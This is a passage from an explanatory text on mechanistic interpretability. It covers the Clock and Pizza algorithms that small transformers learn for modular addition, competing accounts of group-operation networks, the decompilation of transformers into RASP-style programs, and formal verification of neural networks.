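The score is highest when c is the correct sum. For a given c, the right-hand side is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the matrix multiplications after the MLP's rectifiers can compute it.

### The Clock with five numbers

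Researchers now usually call this procedure the Clock, a name from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023). For example, with p = 5 and frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart. Let a = 3 and b = 4.

1. The number 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951).
2. The first identity gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809. The second gives (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. The point (−0.809, 0.588) is at 144°, which is the position of 2.
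3. The score cos(2π(a + b − c)/5) is 1 for c = 2, 0.309 for c = 1 and c = 3, and −0.809 for c = 0 and c = 4. The answer is 2.

In this example, the correct answer scores 0.691 higher than the best wrong answer. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or 0.9985, and the gap shrinks to about 0.0015. The gap is the same for every frequency, because changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers score close to the correct one.

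Such a small gap is a problem because the network gives the correct answer a probability very close to 1. Its loss, the average negative log probability of the correct answer, is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. To reach this loss with one frequency, the network would have to multiply the cosines by about 10,000, and weight decay penalizes weights that large.

Summing the cosines over several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. For example, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If the five key frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, off by 16, scores about 2.6, so multiplying the cosines by about 7 is enough.

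### Testing the account

Waves in the embeddings are only suggestive evidence, so Nanda and colleagues also looked for them in the rest of the network. The matrix that turns MLP activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) account for 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. For 433 of the MLP's 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance.

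They then carried out ablations, in which they removed parts of the network's computation or replaced them with the formulas:

| Change | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's activations | 5.27 |

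Without the ten directions, the network does worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing what the account treats as noise improves the network's performance. The idealised algorithm adds slightly better than the network does, so it describes the network closely but not exactly. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same algorithm. Each had three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks.

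The ablations also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network's performance at earlier stages of training depended on the frequencies it would eventually use. The circuit for these frequencies formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while test performance hardly changed. Test performance then jumped as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely for grokking.

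The account is least complete in explaining how the network multiplies. The identities need products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), and a transformer has few ways of multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention is one, because a head multiplies its attention shares by the values it reads. Two heads in the main network form such products, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two only make the embeddings larger. The remaining products must come mainly from the MLP's rectifiers. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the hidden units but did not derive how rectifiers produce these products.

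*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives one possible mechanism, in a simpler network without attention. Each hidden unit computes ReLU(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)), with φ and ψ chosen at random, and adds this value, multiplied by cos(wc + φ + ψ), to the logit of c. Over many units, the other terms average out, leaving a positive multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock's score. The probability of a correct answer therefore approaches 1 as the number of units grows. The proof uses weights set by hand, so it shows that rectifiers can compute this score, but not that the trained transformer uses them this way.

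### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues asked what happens when a network cannot use attention to multiply. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but the one with constant attention used a different algorithm, which the researchers named the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle, which takes only addition. The midpoints for all pairs with the same sum modulo p lie on one line through the centre. In the example with p = 5, the pairs (1, 1), (0, 2) and (3, 4) all sum to 2 modulo 5. Their midpoints are at 72°, 72° and 252°, at distances of 1, 0.309 and 0.809 from the centre. Since 72° and 252° are opposite directions, the network has to recognise the line whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on.

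Absolute values make this possible, and two rectifiers are enough to compute one. Zhong and colleagues use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Doubling the angle sends both 72° and 252° to 144°, the position of 2. (The trained network combines more terms than this textbook version.) The resulting score is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

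| Candidate c | Clock, any pair with sum 2 | Pizza, pair (3, 4) | Pizza, pair (0, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.095 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.809 | −0.655 | −0.250 |

Both algorithms pick 2 every time, but the Pizza algorithm's lead is much smaller for (0, 2). When two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, which makes the correct line hard to identify.

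The network compensates for this by running several copies of the Pizza algorithm on circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%. The embeddings contained three more circles, on which the pairs that cause errors on the first three are close together. With all six, the network made no errors. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to answer everything correctly.

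Two measurements distinguish the algorithms automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza averages the embeddings, so the two responses are the same. The Clock multiplies them, so the response to a change in one number's embedding depends on the other number. The similarity of the responses was 99.4% in the network with constant attention and 33.4% in the one with ordinary attention.

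The other measurement, distance irrelevance, is low when the correct answer's logit depends mainly on the difference between a and b, as it does in the Pizza's formula. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues also compared both formulas with all the logits of the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock's about 75%.

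They then trained many networks with attention set at various strengths between constant and ordinary. Stronger attention tended to produce the Clock, and the switch from the Pizza to the Clock came at a higher strength in wider networks. At intermediate strengths, a network can run the Clock on some of its circles and the Pizza on others.

These two algorithms do not cover everything that networks learn. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study met its strict criterion for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left analysing them for future work.

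### The dispute over group operations

Modular addition is a group operation. Roughly, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, a neutral element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element that undoes it. Another group is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all such groups. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations whose entries are the cosines and sines of the Clock. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each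 candidate c, and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum, the trace, is largest when the final matrix is the identity, as it is for the correct answer.

In a network trained on S5, the traces for two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Networks trained from other random starting points used other combinations of representations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general principle is the same across networks but the particular circuits are largely arbitrary.

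Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks with the same architecture. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is a single number, +1 or −1. They also found that the input each hidden unit received from a rearrangement took only a few distinct values.

A hidden unit can test whether two rearrangements, applied in sequence, move the fifth object to the first place. The earlier rearrangement moves the fifth object to some intermediate place, and the later one moves the object in some place to the first place. The fifth object ends up first exactly when these two places are the same. The weights assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places, and the unit receives the difference between the two places' values, which is zero only if the places match. Twenty-five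 such tests, one for each pair of object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement. The rearrangements that send a given object to a given place form a coset, so Stander and colleagues named the mechanism a coset circuit.

They tested this account with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one rearrangement's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs left it at 100%. A rectifier outputs zero whenever the difference is negative, so a coset circuit should work better with an absolute value in its place. When they made this change, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. They saw no reason to expect this from the representation account, and they argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted the coset account equally well.

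In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both sides had correctly described individual hidden units but had not worked out how the units combine. The connection is easiest to see with four objects, where every rearrangement corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a regular tetrahedron that moves its corners in the same way. The matrices of these movements form a representation.

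Suppose a hidden unit receives the position of one corner along a fixed direction. This number is a weighted sum of the matrix entries, as in the representation account, but it is also constant on cosets because it depends only on where that corner ends up. For S5, the corresponding figure has five corners in four-dimensional space, and a complete circuit needs at least 25 hidden units, one for each ordered pair of corners. Another representation with matrices of the same size needs a figure with ten corners and at least 100 units, which would explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned that representation less often.

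To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They ran the programs on 100 networks trained on S5. The program based on their own account proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It proved no minimum accuracy for most of the others, and in many of these they found that the hidden units departed from the predicted pattern. The program based on the coset account proved no minimum accuracy for any network.

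A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an account, since an informal explanation can be turned into a proof in more than one way. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, the original results did little to confirm it. The unified account has stronger support, but only for about half of the networks.

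### A claim of one algorithm behind the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers below 91 that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on. Those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

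This does not work directly for a prime such as 113, which cannot be split into smaller factors. But a hidden unit with a given frequency is active when the answer is in a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one group, and the groups for several frequencies overlap only at the answer.

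They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers under many settings. In the first layer, the input to nearly every hidden unit was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency. When they replaced the hidden units of MLPs with such waves, accuracy stayed at 100%. Later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of p, and a theorem in the paper suggests why so few are enough. For p = 113, it implies that six equally weighted frequencies chosen at random have at least a 90% chance of putting the correct answer more than 0.6 ahead of every other answer.

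*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends part of this account to groups that combine several modular additions. In a network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to add modulo 3 and modulo 5 at the same time, every unit ended up with a single frequency for the combined task.

McCracken and colleagues list several gaps in their account. They do not know how many hidden units each frequency needs, or why a network with trainable embeddings or an extra layer uses only a few frequencies while a one-layer MLP without trainable embeddings uses all of them. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues' results for rearrangements.

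The abstract algorithm also doesn't specify whether the network multiplies the two embeddings or averages them. This choice determines whether the correct answer's logit drops when a and b are on opposite sides of a circle. The claim that there is one algorithm and the claim that there are at least two are compatible because they describe the same networks at different levels of detail.

### What made the case tractable

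Stander and colleagues list three advantages they had over researchers who study real-world models. Their network was small, each input had exactly one correct answer, and they could run the network on every possible input. Running every input makes it possible to calculate a Fourier transform exactly and measure accuracy without sampling. Modular addition with p = 113 has 12,769 inputs and S5 has 14,400, whereas a language model has far too many to list.

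Researchers could also draw on group theory, which already supplied short lists of the patterns that a network might use, such as the 56 frequencies for p = 113. S5 has 156 subgroups, and each divides the rearrangements into cosets, so Stander and colleagues could compare every hidden unit with every subgroup. No such list exists for the patterns that a language model might use to summarise a contract. Even with these lists, two teams that examined the same kind of network recognised different pieces of group theory in it and reached conflicting conclusions.

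Once researchers know a pattern, they can look for it in other models. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a hidden unit in a model trained on a larger arithmetic task almost perfectly matches the known circuit for modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the products from the trigonometric identities in a model that generates an image of the answer. Researchers have since found similar waves in pretrained language models.

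Nanda and colleagues did a great deal of manual work to find the pattern, even though their network had only about 227,000 weights and performed a single task. The largest version of GPT-2 has more than 6,000 times as many weights.

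## Translating small transformers into short programs

For modular addition, a person had to recognise the trigonometry in the weights. A method that extracts algorithms automatically needs a fixed language to write them in. For transformers, researchers mostly use RASP, a family of small programming languages.

### RASP and its three operations

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). The name is short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry for each token of the input. A program starts with two of them, the tokens and their positions (counted from 0), and builds further variables with three operations:

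- *Select* compares all pairs of positions and marks, for each position, the positions that meet a condition such as "holds the same token" or "comes earlier".
- *Aggregate* averages a variable over the marked positions.
- *Elementwise* operations apply a function to each entry separately.

A select and an aggregate together correspond to an attention head, and an elementwise operation corresponds to an MLP layer. For the text "hey" and the condition "comes earlier", the first position selects nothing, the second selects the first, and the third selects the first two. Aggregating the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with this selection averages the selected numbers for each position, which gives 0 (for the empty selection), 1 and 1.5.

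To reverse a text of length n, a program copies the token at position n − 1 − i to each position i, which turns "hey" into "yeh". The program must first find n. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains how to do this with a variable that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The variable's average over the whole text is 1/n, or 0.2 for five tokens, and an elementwise operation can turn 1/n into n. Reversal therefore takes two rounds of attention, one to average the variable and one to copy the tokens.

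### From programs to weights and back

In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues describe a compiler they wrote that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the compiler encodes the condition of each select operation in attention matrices. It writes functions with finitely many inputs as lookup tables and approximates continuous functions to whatever accuracy the user requires.

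Researchers know which algorithm a compiled network runs, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions two collections of programs for such tests, one with 121 programs that GPT-4 wrote and another with 86. Compiled networks can also be used as training data. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Thurnherr and Riesen generated many pairs of programs and compiled weights, then trained another network on these pairs to translate weights back into programs.

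Compiled networks differ from trained ones, however. Their attention either selects a position or ignores it, and they often have more layers than they need. A trained network also may not follow the program a person would write for its task. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained transformers with those of their RASP programs, and the two matched only partly on the task of reversing a text. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues instead trained modified transformers, with discrete variables and attention, that researchers could read as programs, but decompiling an ordinary trained transformer remained an open problem.

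### MIPS: from recurrent networks to Python

For small recurrent networks, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole path from weights to code. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest recurrent network that learns the task with perfect test accuracy.
2. It rewrites the weights in a standard form. This removes some of the arbitrary rescaling and mixing of coordinates that training leaves behind.
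3. It groups the network's hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It looks for short formulas that reproduce the resulting lookup tables and puts them into a Python loop.

For a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, one for the current output digit and one for the carry. The resulting program performs ordinary written addition, in which the new carry is 1 if at least two of the old carry and the two input digits are 1. To add 3 and 1 (011 and 001), the program works from the right. It gets 0 and carries 1, gets 0 and carries 1 again, and then gets 1, so the result is 100, or 4. Michaud and colleagues used verification software to prove that the program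 adds any two binary numbers correctly.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in the benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from example inputs and outputs, solved 30, and it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. That comparison dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current language models. The benchmark also included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly.

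MIPS recovered a program for running totals modulo 3 but not for any modulus from 4 to 8. It also failed whenever the task was to find the most frequent digit, because the networks stored continuous quantities, which a finite list of states describes poorly.

### An exact translation into D-RASP

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work with transformers and do not need discrete states. They write their programs in D-RASP, a new dialect of RASP. Its select operation gives every pair of positions a score, whereas the original RASP only marks each pair as selected or not. Its aggregate operation then takes a softmax average, as an attention head does.

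The translation starts from the forward pass. The first residual stream is X = T·E + P, where T records the tokens, E holds their embeddings and P holds the position embeddings, a learned row of numbers for each position. An attention head scores pairs of positions with X·Q·Kᵀ·Xᵀ. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

T·(E·Q·Kᵀ·Eᵀ)·Tᵀ + T·(E·Q·Kᵀ·Pᵀ) + (P·Q·Kᵀ·Eᵀ)·Tᵀ + P·Q·Kᵀ·Pᵀ

The first bracket is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the score that one token contributes when it attends to another. The other three terms contain similar tables for a token and a position, a position and a token, and two positions. The coordinates of the residual stream, which mean little individually, do not appear in any of the four tables. Doubling Q and halving K would change the weights but not the tables.

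Each term becomes a select line in the program. The head's output splits in the same way into an average of tokens and an average of positions, which become two aggregate lines. In later layers, these averages serve as additional variables and the process repeats. At the end, *project* lines convert each variable into its contribution to the logits. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines: four selects, two aggregates, one elementwise operation, five projects and a final softmax.

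Huang and colleagues prove that such a program has exactly the same outputs as the transformer if layer normalisation is linear. In GPT-2 it is not linear, because it divides each row of the residual stream by that row's own spread. A token's contribution then depends on everything else in the row, and the sum no longer splits into separate terms. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the spread with a constant and absorb the remaining steps into the neighbouring matrices. They cite Baroni and colleagues in support, who fine-tuned language models to tolerate the replacement with little loss of performance. But fine-tuning changes the weights, whereas decompilation has to make the replacement in a network as it stands, and whether this works depends on the network.

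The other difficulty is that the programs can be very long. To make MLPs easier to read, Huang and colleagues try to split each one into separate operations, one for each input variable. With four heads, each layer then multiplies the number of variables by ten, because every variable gains four averaged copies, one per head, and each of these five gains a version that has passed through the MLP. Each head also needs a select line for every pair of variables. With four heads per layer, a one-layer network becomes a program of 56 lines and a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616 lines, 16 million of which are selects for pairs of variables in the last layer. By the same formula, the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than 10³² lines.

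### Pruning by intervention

The method never writes out the long program. It first removes connections between whole heads and MLPs, then removes individual paths through the remaining ones, and finally removes single select terms. Each connection has an adjustable gate. A training procedure closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output probabilities close to the original network's. Closing a gate replaces the values on that connection with a constant that is the same for every input, so the connection no longer carries information. (For select terms, the constant is zero.)

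These interventions show that the remaining connections are enough to reproduce the outputs. Unlike the patches on the maximum networks, they do not test what happens when a variable takes the value it would have on a different input. But the variables come directly from the network's weights, so they are more closely linked to its internal steps than the variables of a program fitted only to the outputs would be.

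Huang and colleagues repeat the pruning with different penalties on length and choose the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. Two answers match only if they agree at every position that counted in training. If no program reaches 90%, the decompilation has failed.

The last step tries to replace the remaining matrices with entries from a library of *primitives*. For example, one primitive selects positions with the same token, and another selects the preceding position. A replacement is kept if match accuracy stays above 95% of its value after pruning. Where no primitive fits, the method trains the matrix to contain mostly zeros and whole numbers. This training optimises performance on the task, so it could make the program more correct but less faithful to the transformer, although a floor on match accuracy limits the loss of faithfulness.

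Primitives replaced 34% of the selects, 30% of the projects and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. Readers have to interpret the rest from tables with labelled rows and columns or, for MLPs, from sample inputs and outputs. The simplification also brought two published programs below the 90% mark. A program that solves three interleaved majority votes fell from 92% to 80%, and one for counting fell from 94% to 86%.

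### The most frequent letter

One of the tasks is to find the most frequent letter in a string. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer network on it, the ones whose translations have 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Pruning cut both to the same three lines, which in simplified notation are:

```
shares = aggregate(tokens, all positions so far, equally)
logits = project(shares, each letter to itself)
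prediction = softmax(logits)
```

For the string "abb", the network reads five tokens, including a start marker and a separator. The first line gives a share of 0.2 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.2 for each marker. The second line multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000 and ignores the markers, so the logits are 2,000 for a and 4,000 for b. After the softmax, b has a probability of practically 1.

No finite weighted automaton can compute a letter's share of a string exactly, and MIPS failed on tasks of this type, but D-RASP can express the computation in one line. The program for the one-layer network has a match accuracy of 99%. Its accuracy on the task itself rounds to 100%, slightly better than the network's 98.4% on the longest strings.

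The program also leaves out details of where the computation takes place. Ten one-layer networks trained from different random starting points had seven different pruned circuits between them, but all ten were translated into the same program.

### Brackets nested to depth four

Another network had to handle nested brackets. The letter a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, and at most four brackets may be open at once. At every step, the network outputs the set of symbols that may come next, including an end marker. The extracted program has four lines:

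```
shares = aggregate(tokens, all positions so far, equally)
checked = elementwise(shares)
logits = project(checked, each symbol to itself)
prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

The sigmoid converts each logit into a separate verdict, and a positive logit means that the symbol is allowed. The elementwise operation did not match any primitive, so Huang and colleagues inspected its outputs on sample inputs. They found three rules:

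- An opening bracket is allowed if the share of a minus the share of b is less than four times the share of the start marker.
- A closing bracket is allowed if the share of a is greater than the share of b.
- The end marker is allowed if the two shares are equal.

The start marker is needed because the length of the text cannot be determined from averages. The marker occurs once, so its share equals that of a single token, and the first rule therefore means "fewer than four brackets are open".

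| Text so far | Share of a | Share of b | Share of start marker | Allowed next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aab | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | a, b |
| aabb | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | a, end |
| aaaa | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | b |

The program's match accuracy of 99% is for the version in which the elementwise operation is still a trained MLP. The three rules are a person's summary of that MLP. They are correct for the task, since each follows from the number of open brackets.

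A learner that only queried this network would find an automaton whose states record how many brackets are open, from zero to four. The automaton would move up one state at every a and down one at every b. The extracted program gives the same answers by recounting the whole text at every position instead of updating a state.

The programs for depths two and twelve are more complicated versions of the same idea. Their attention weights opening and closing brackets unequally, and later lines compensate for this.

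### The induction head as a program

A third network copies a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. Its program describes an induction head, the mechanism that continues ABA with B:

1. Each position stores the token at the preceding position.
2. The current position selects the position whose stored token equals the current token, and retrieves the token there.
3. The retrieved token goes directly to the logits, along with a small constant that favours the end marker when nothing else does.

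Suppose the network has read 14, 23, 6 and a separator, and has started its copy with 14. The first 23 has 14 stored as its preceding token, so the second step selects that position and retrieves 23. The program specifies how the network detects the repetition and how it gets from attending to a token to predicting it, both of which the usual description of an induction head leaves unspecified. In this network, the mapping from attended token to prediction is a multiple of the identity matrix.

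A circuit for the same behaviour would need connections from the answer to every earlier position, because the matching token could be anywhere. The program needs one select line, and it works for any length up to the network's limit. (The reported accuracies are hard to reconcile. The program and the network are each right at least 99% of the time, so they should agree at least 98% of the time, but the reported match accuracy is 94%. The figures may come from different samples.)

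If numbers can repeat but pairs of neighbouring numbers can't, the network has to match two tokens at once. Huang and colleagues decompiled one such network at two stages of training. At the earlier stage, it compared the two tokens separately and added the scores. At the later stage, its MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into a single variable and the network matched on that. It performed about equally well at both stages.

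### Short programs and length generalization

Huang and colleagues set out to test a conjecture about length generalization, or correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle long ones if a short program solves the task. They used RASP-L, a dialect in which a position normally reads only itself and earlier positions. Later work made the idea more precise with C-RASP, a dialect based on counting. Huang and colleagues prove that, with rounded numbers and some restrictions on its matrices, D-RASP without positions computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

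The conjecture concerns whether a short program exists for the task, but a trained network may not run that program even if it exists. To find out whether it does, Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks, with one to four layers, on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they tried many settings and kept the network that generalized best, plus some others for comparison.

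| | Length-generalizing tasks | Of these, decompiled | Other tasks | Of these, decompiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The networks did not generalize to longer inputs on three algorithmic tasks: copying strings with many repetitions, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s (parity), which is also difficult for transformers in theory. A network trained to recognize strings made up only of an even number of a's did generalize. Its program compares the current position with the position of the start marker, a shortcut that fails when the strings can contain other symbols.

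The successes are good evidence that these networks run short programs, because the method derives the programs from the weights and checks them against the network on long inputs. They also fit well with the explanation that the networks generalize because they run short programs, but they don't show that it is correct.

### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues think that when the method fails on a network that does not generalize, the network probably runs no short program. They accept that the method could also miss a program that exists, either because the network depends on nonlinear layer normalisation or because its MLPs cannot be split, but they describe this as uncommon.

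Decompilation failed on 11 tasks. In five of these, the network had perfect accuracy on every range of lengths, so failure on such networks seems less rare than the researchers suggest. All five failures occurred when the method replaced layer normalisation with a linear step.

The clearest example is the language of brackets nested to depth three, where the method failed even though it succeeded at depths two, four and twelve. A short program for depth three certainly exists, since changing the four in the depth-four rules to a three produces one. The network had a single layer with a single head and made no errors up to length 150. We can't tell from the failure whether the network used a different algorithm or counted brackets in much the same way and then used normalisation, a simple but nonlinear step, to enlarge small differences between the counts.

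For another of the five, it is more plausible that no short program exists. The language consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. In theory, C-RASP cannot express it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the network makes errors on harder strings, and that their test missed them because it used random strings, which were too easy.

They also tried pruning the failed networks while keeping the original layer normalisation. Most still needed a large share of their connections, which suggests that normalisation was not the only obstacle. But a network with many necessary connections can still have a short description. For example, most of the hidden units in the modular addition network contribute to its answer, and one formula with a few cosines describes them, though the D-RASP library contains no cosines.

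For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting points. Of the 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups only partly overlapped. On copying with unique pairs, all ten networks generalized but only seven could be decompiled. On the interleaved majority votes, two could be decompiled although none generalized.

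Whether a network can be decompiled also depends on which inputs the program has to match. Six networks were almost perfect on the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. When Huang and colleagues required the program to match the network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six. These three had short programs for the inputs they handled well, but the programs stop matching on longer inputs and so cannot explain why the networks fail there.

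A failed decompilation therefore shows only that the search found no short D-RASP program, with linear normalisation, that matched the network on the chosen lengths. When the network also fails to generalise, it is reasonable to guess that no short program exists, but decompilation has not confirmed this.

### Whole language models and sub-programs

Huang and colleagues have not applied their method to a large language model. The method currently requires GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most newer models have replaced. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. A program that reproduced the model's behaviour would have to include knowledge of grammar and the world, and methods for many different tasks.

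They think it more plausible that language models contain short sub-programs for particular algorithmic tasks, mainly because other researchers have found induction heads in real language models, and these heads work in essentially the same way as the extracted copying program. Nobody has yet tested whether decompilation can isolate such a sub-program. Researchers would presumably have to restrict the inputs to one task, and the extracted program would then stop matching the model on other inputs, as earlier programs did outside the training lengths.

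## Proving the accuracy of networks that find a maximum

Huang and colleagues compared their extracted programs with the networks on samples of inputs, so their tests could have missed rare disagreements. Researchers in formal verification, a branch of computer science, look for proofs that cover every input in a stated range. Their standard tools don't use a description of the network's algorithm. In a smaller line of work, which began in 2024 with transformers that find the largest number in a list, researchers use such a description to shorten the proofs.

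### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a given property of a network. The property consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, both written as inequalities. For an image classifier, a typical property is that the correct label keeps the highest score as long as no colour value changes by more than 1/255.

The most common method, bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose we want to prove that the first maximum network, ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), never returns more than 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The first hidden unit receives x − y, which is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1. The second unit's output is also between 0 and 1, and the third outputs 0, so the total is at most 2. This bound is true but too weak to prove the claim, because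 the ranges ignore that x − y can be large only when y is small.

Verifiers tighten such bounds by splitting the problem into cases and using formulas in x and y as bounds. If x is at most y, the first unit outputs 0 and the network returns y. If x is greater than y, the first unit outputs x − y and the network returns x. Neither x nor y can exceed 1, which proves the property. But in the worst case, each additional rectifier doubles the number of cases.

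*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual contest between such tools. The contest had 30 sets of problems, up from 25 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 the tools attempted problems on networks ranging from about 100 weights to the 138 million of VGGNet-16, an image classifier. A tool that runs out of time on a problem scores nothing for it.

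Transformers are harder to verify. The contest's two vision transformers for classifying images have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation. A sentence classifier has about 4,000 weights and takes 30 numbers as input. Some image generators in the contest, which combine several kinds of layer, are much larger.

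The format requires precise properties. In one set of problems, the property is that a network predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part keeps its prediction within a given range. In another, it is that a larger input always produces a larger output. "Answers helpfully" can't yet be stated this precisely, because nobody has found inequalities on a language model's logits that hold exactly when its reply is helpful. Helpfulness also concerns every possible prompt, while many of the contest's properties cover only a small region around one input.

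A successful verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, neither of which states the network's algorithm. Given enough time, it would return the same verdict on both of the small maximum networks, although they implement different algorithms.

### A transformer that picks the largest of four numbers

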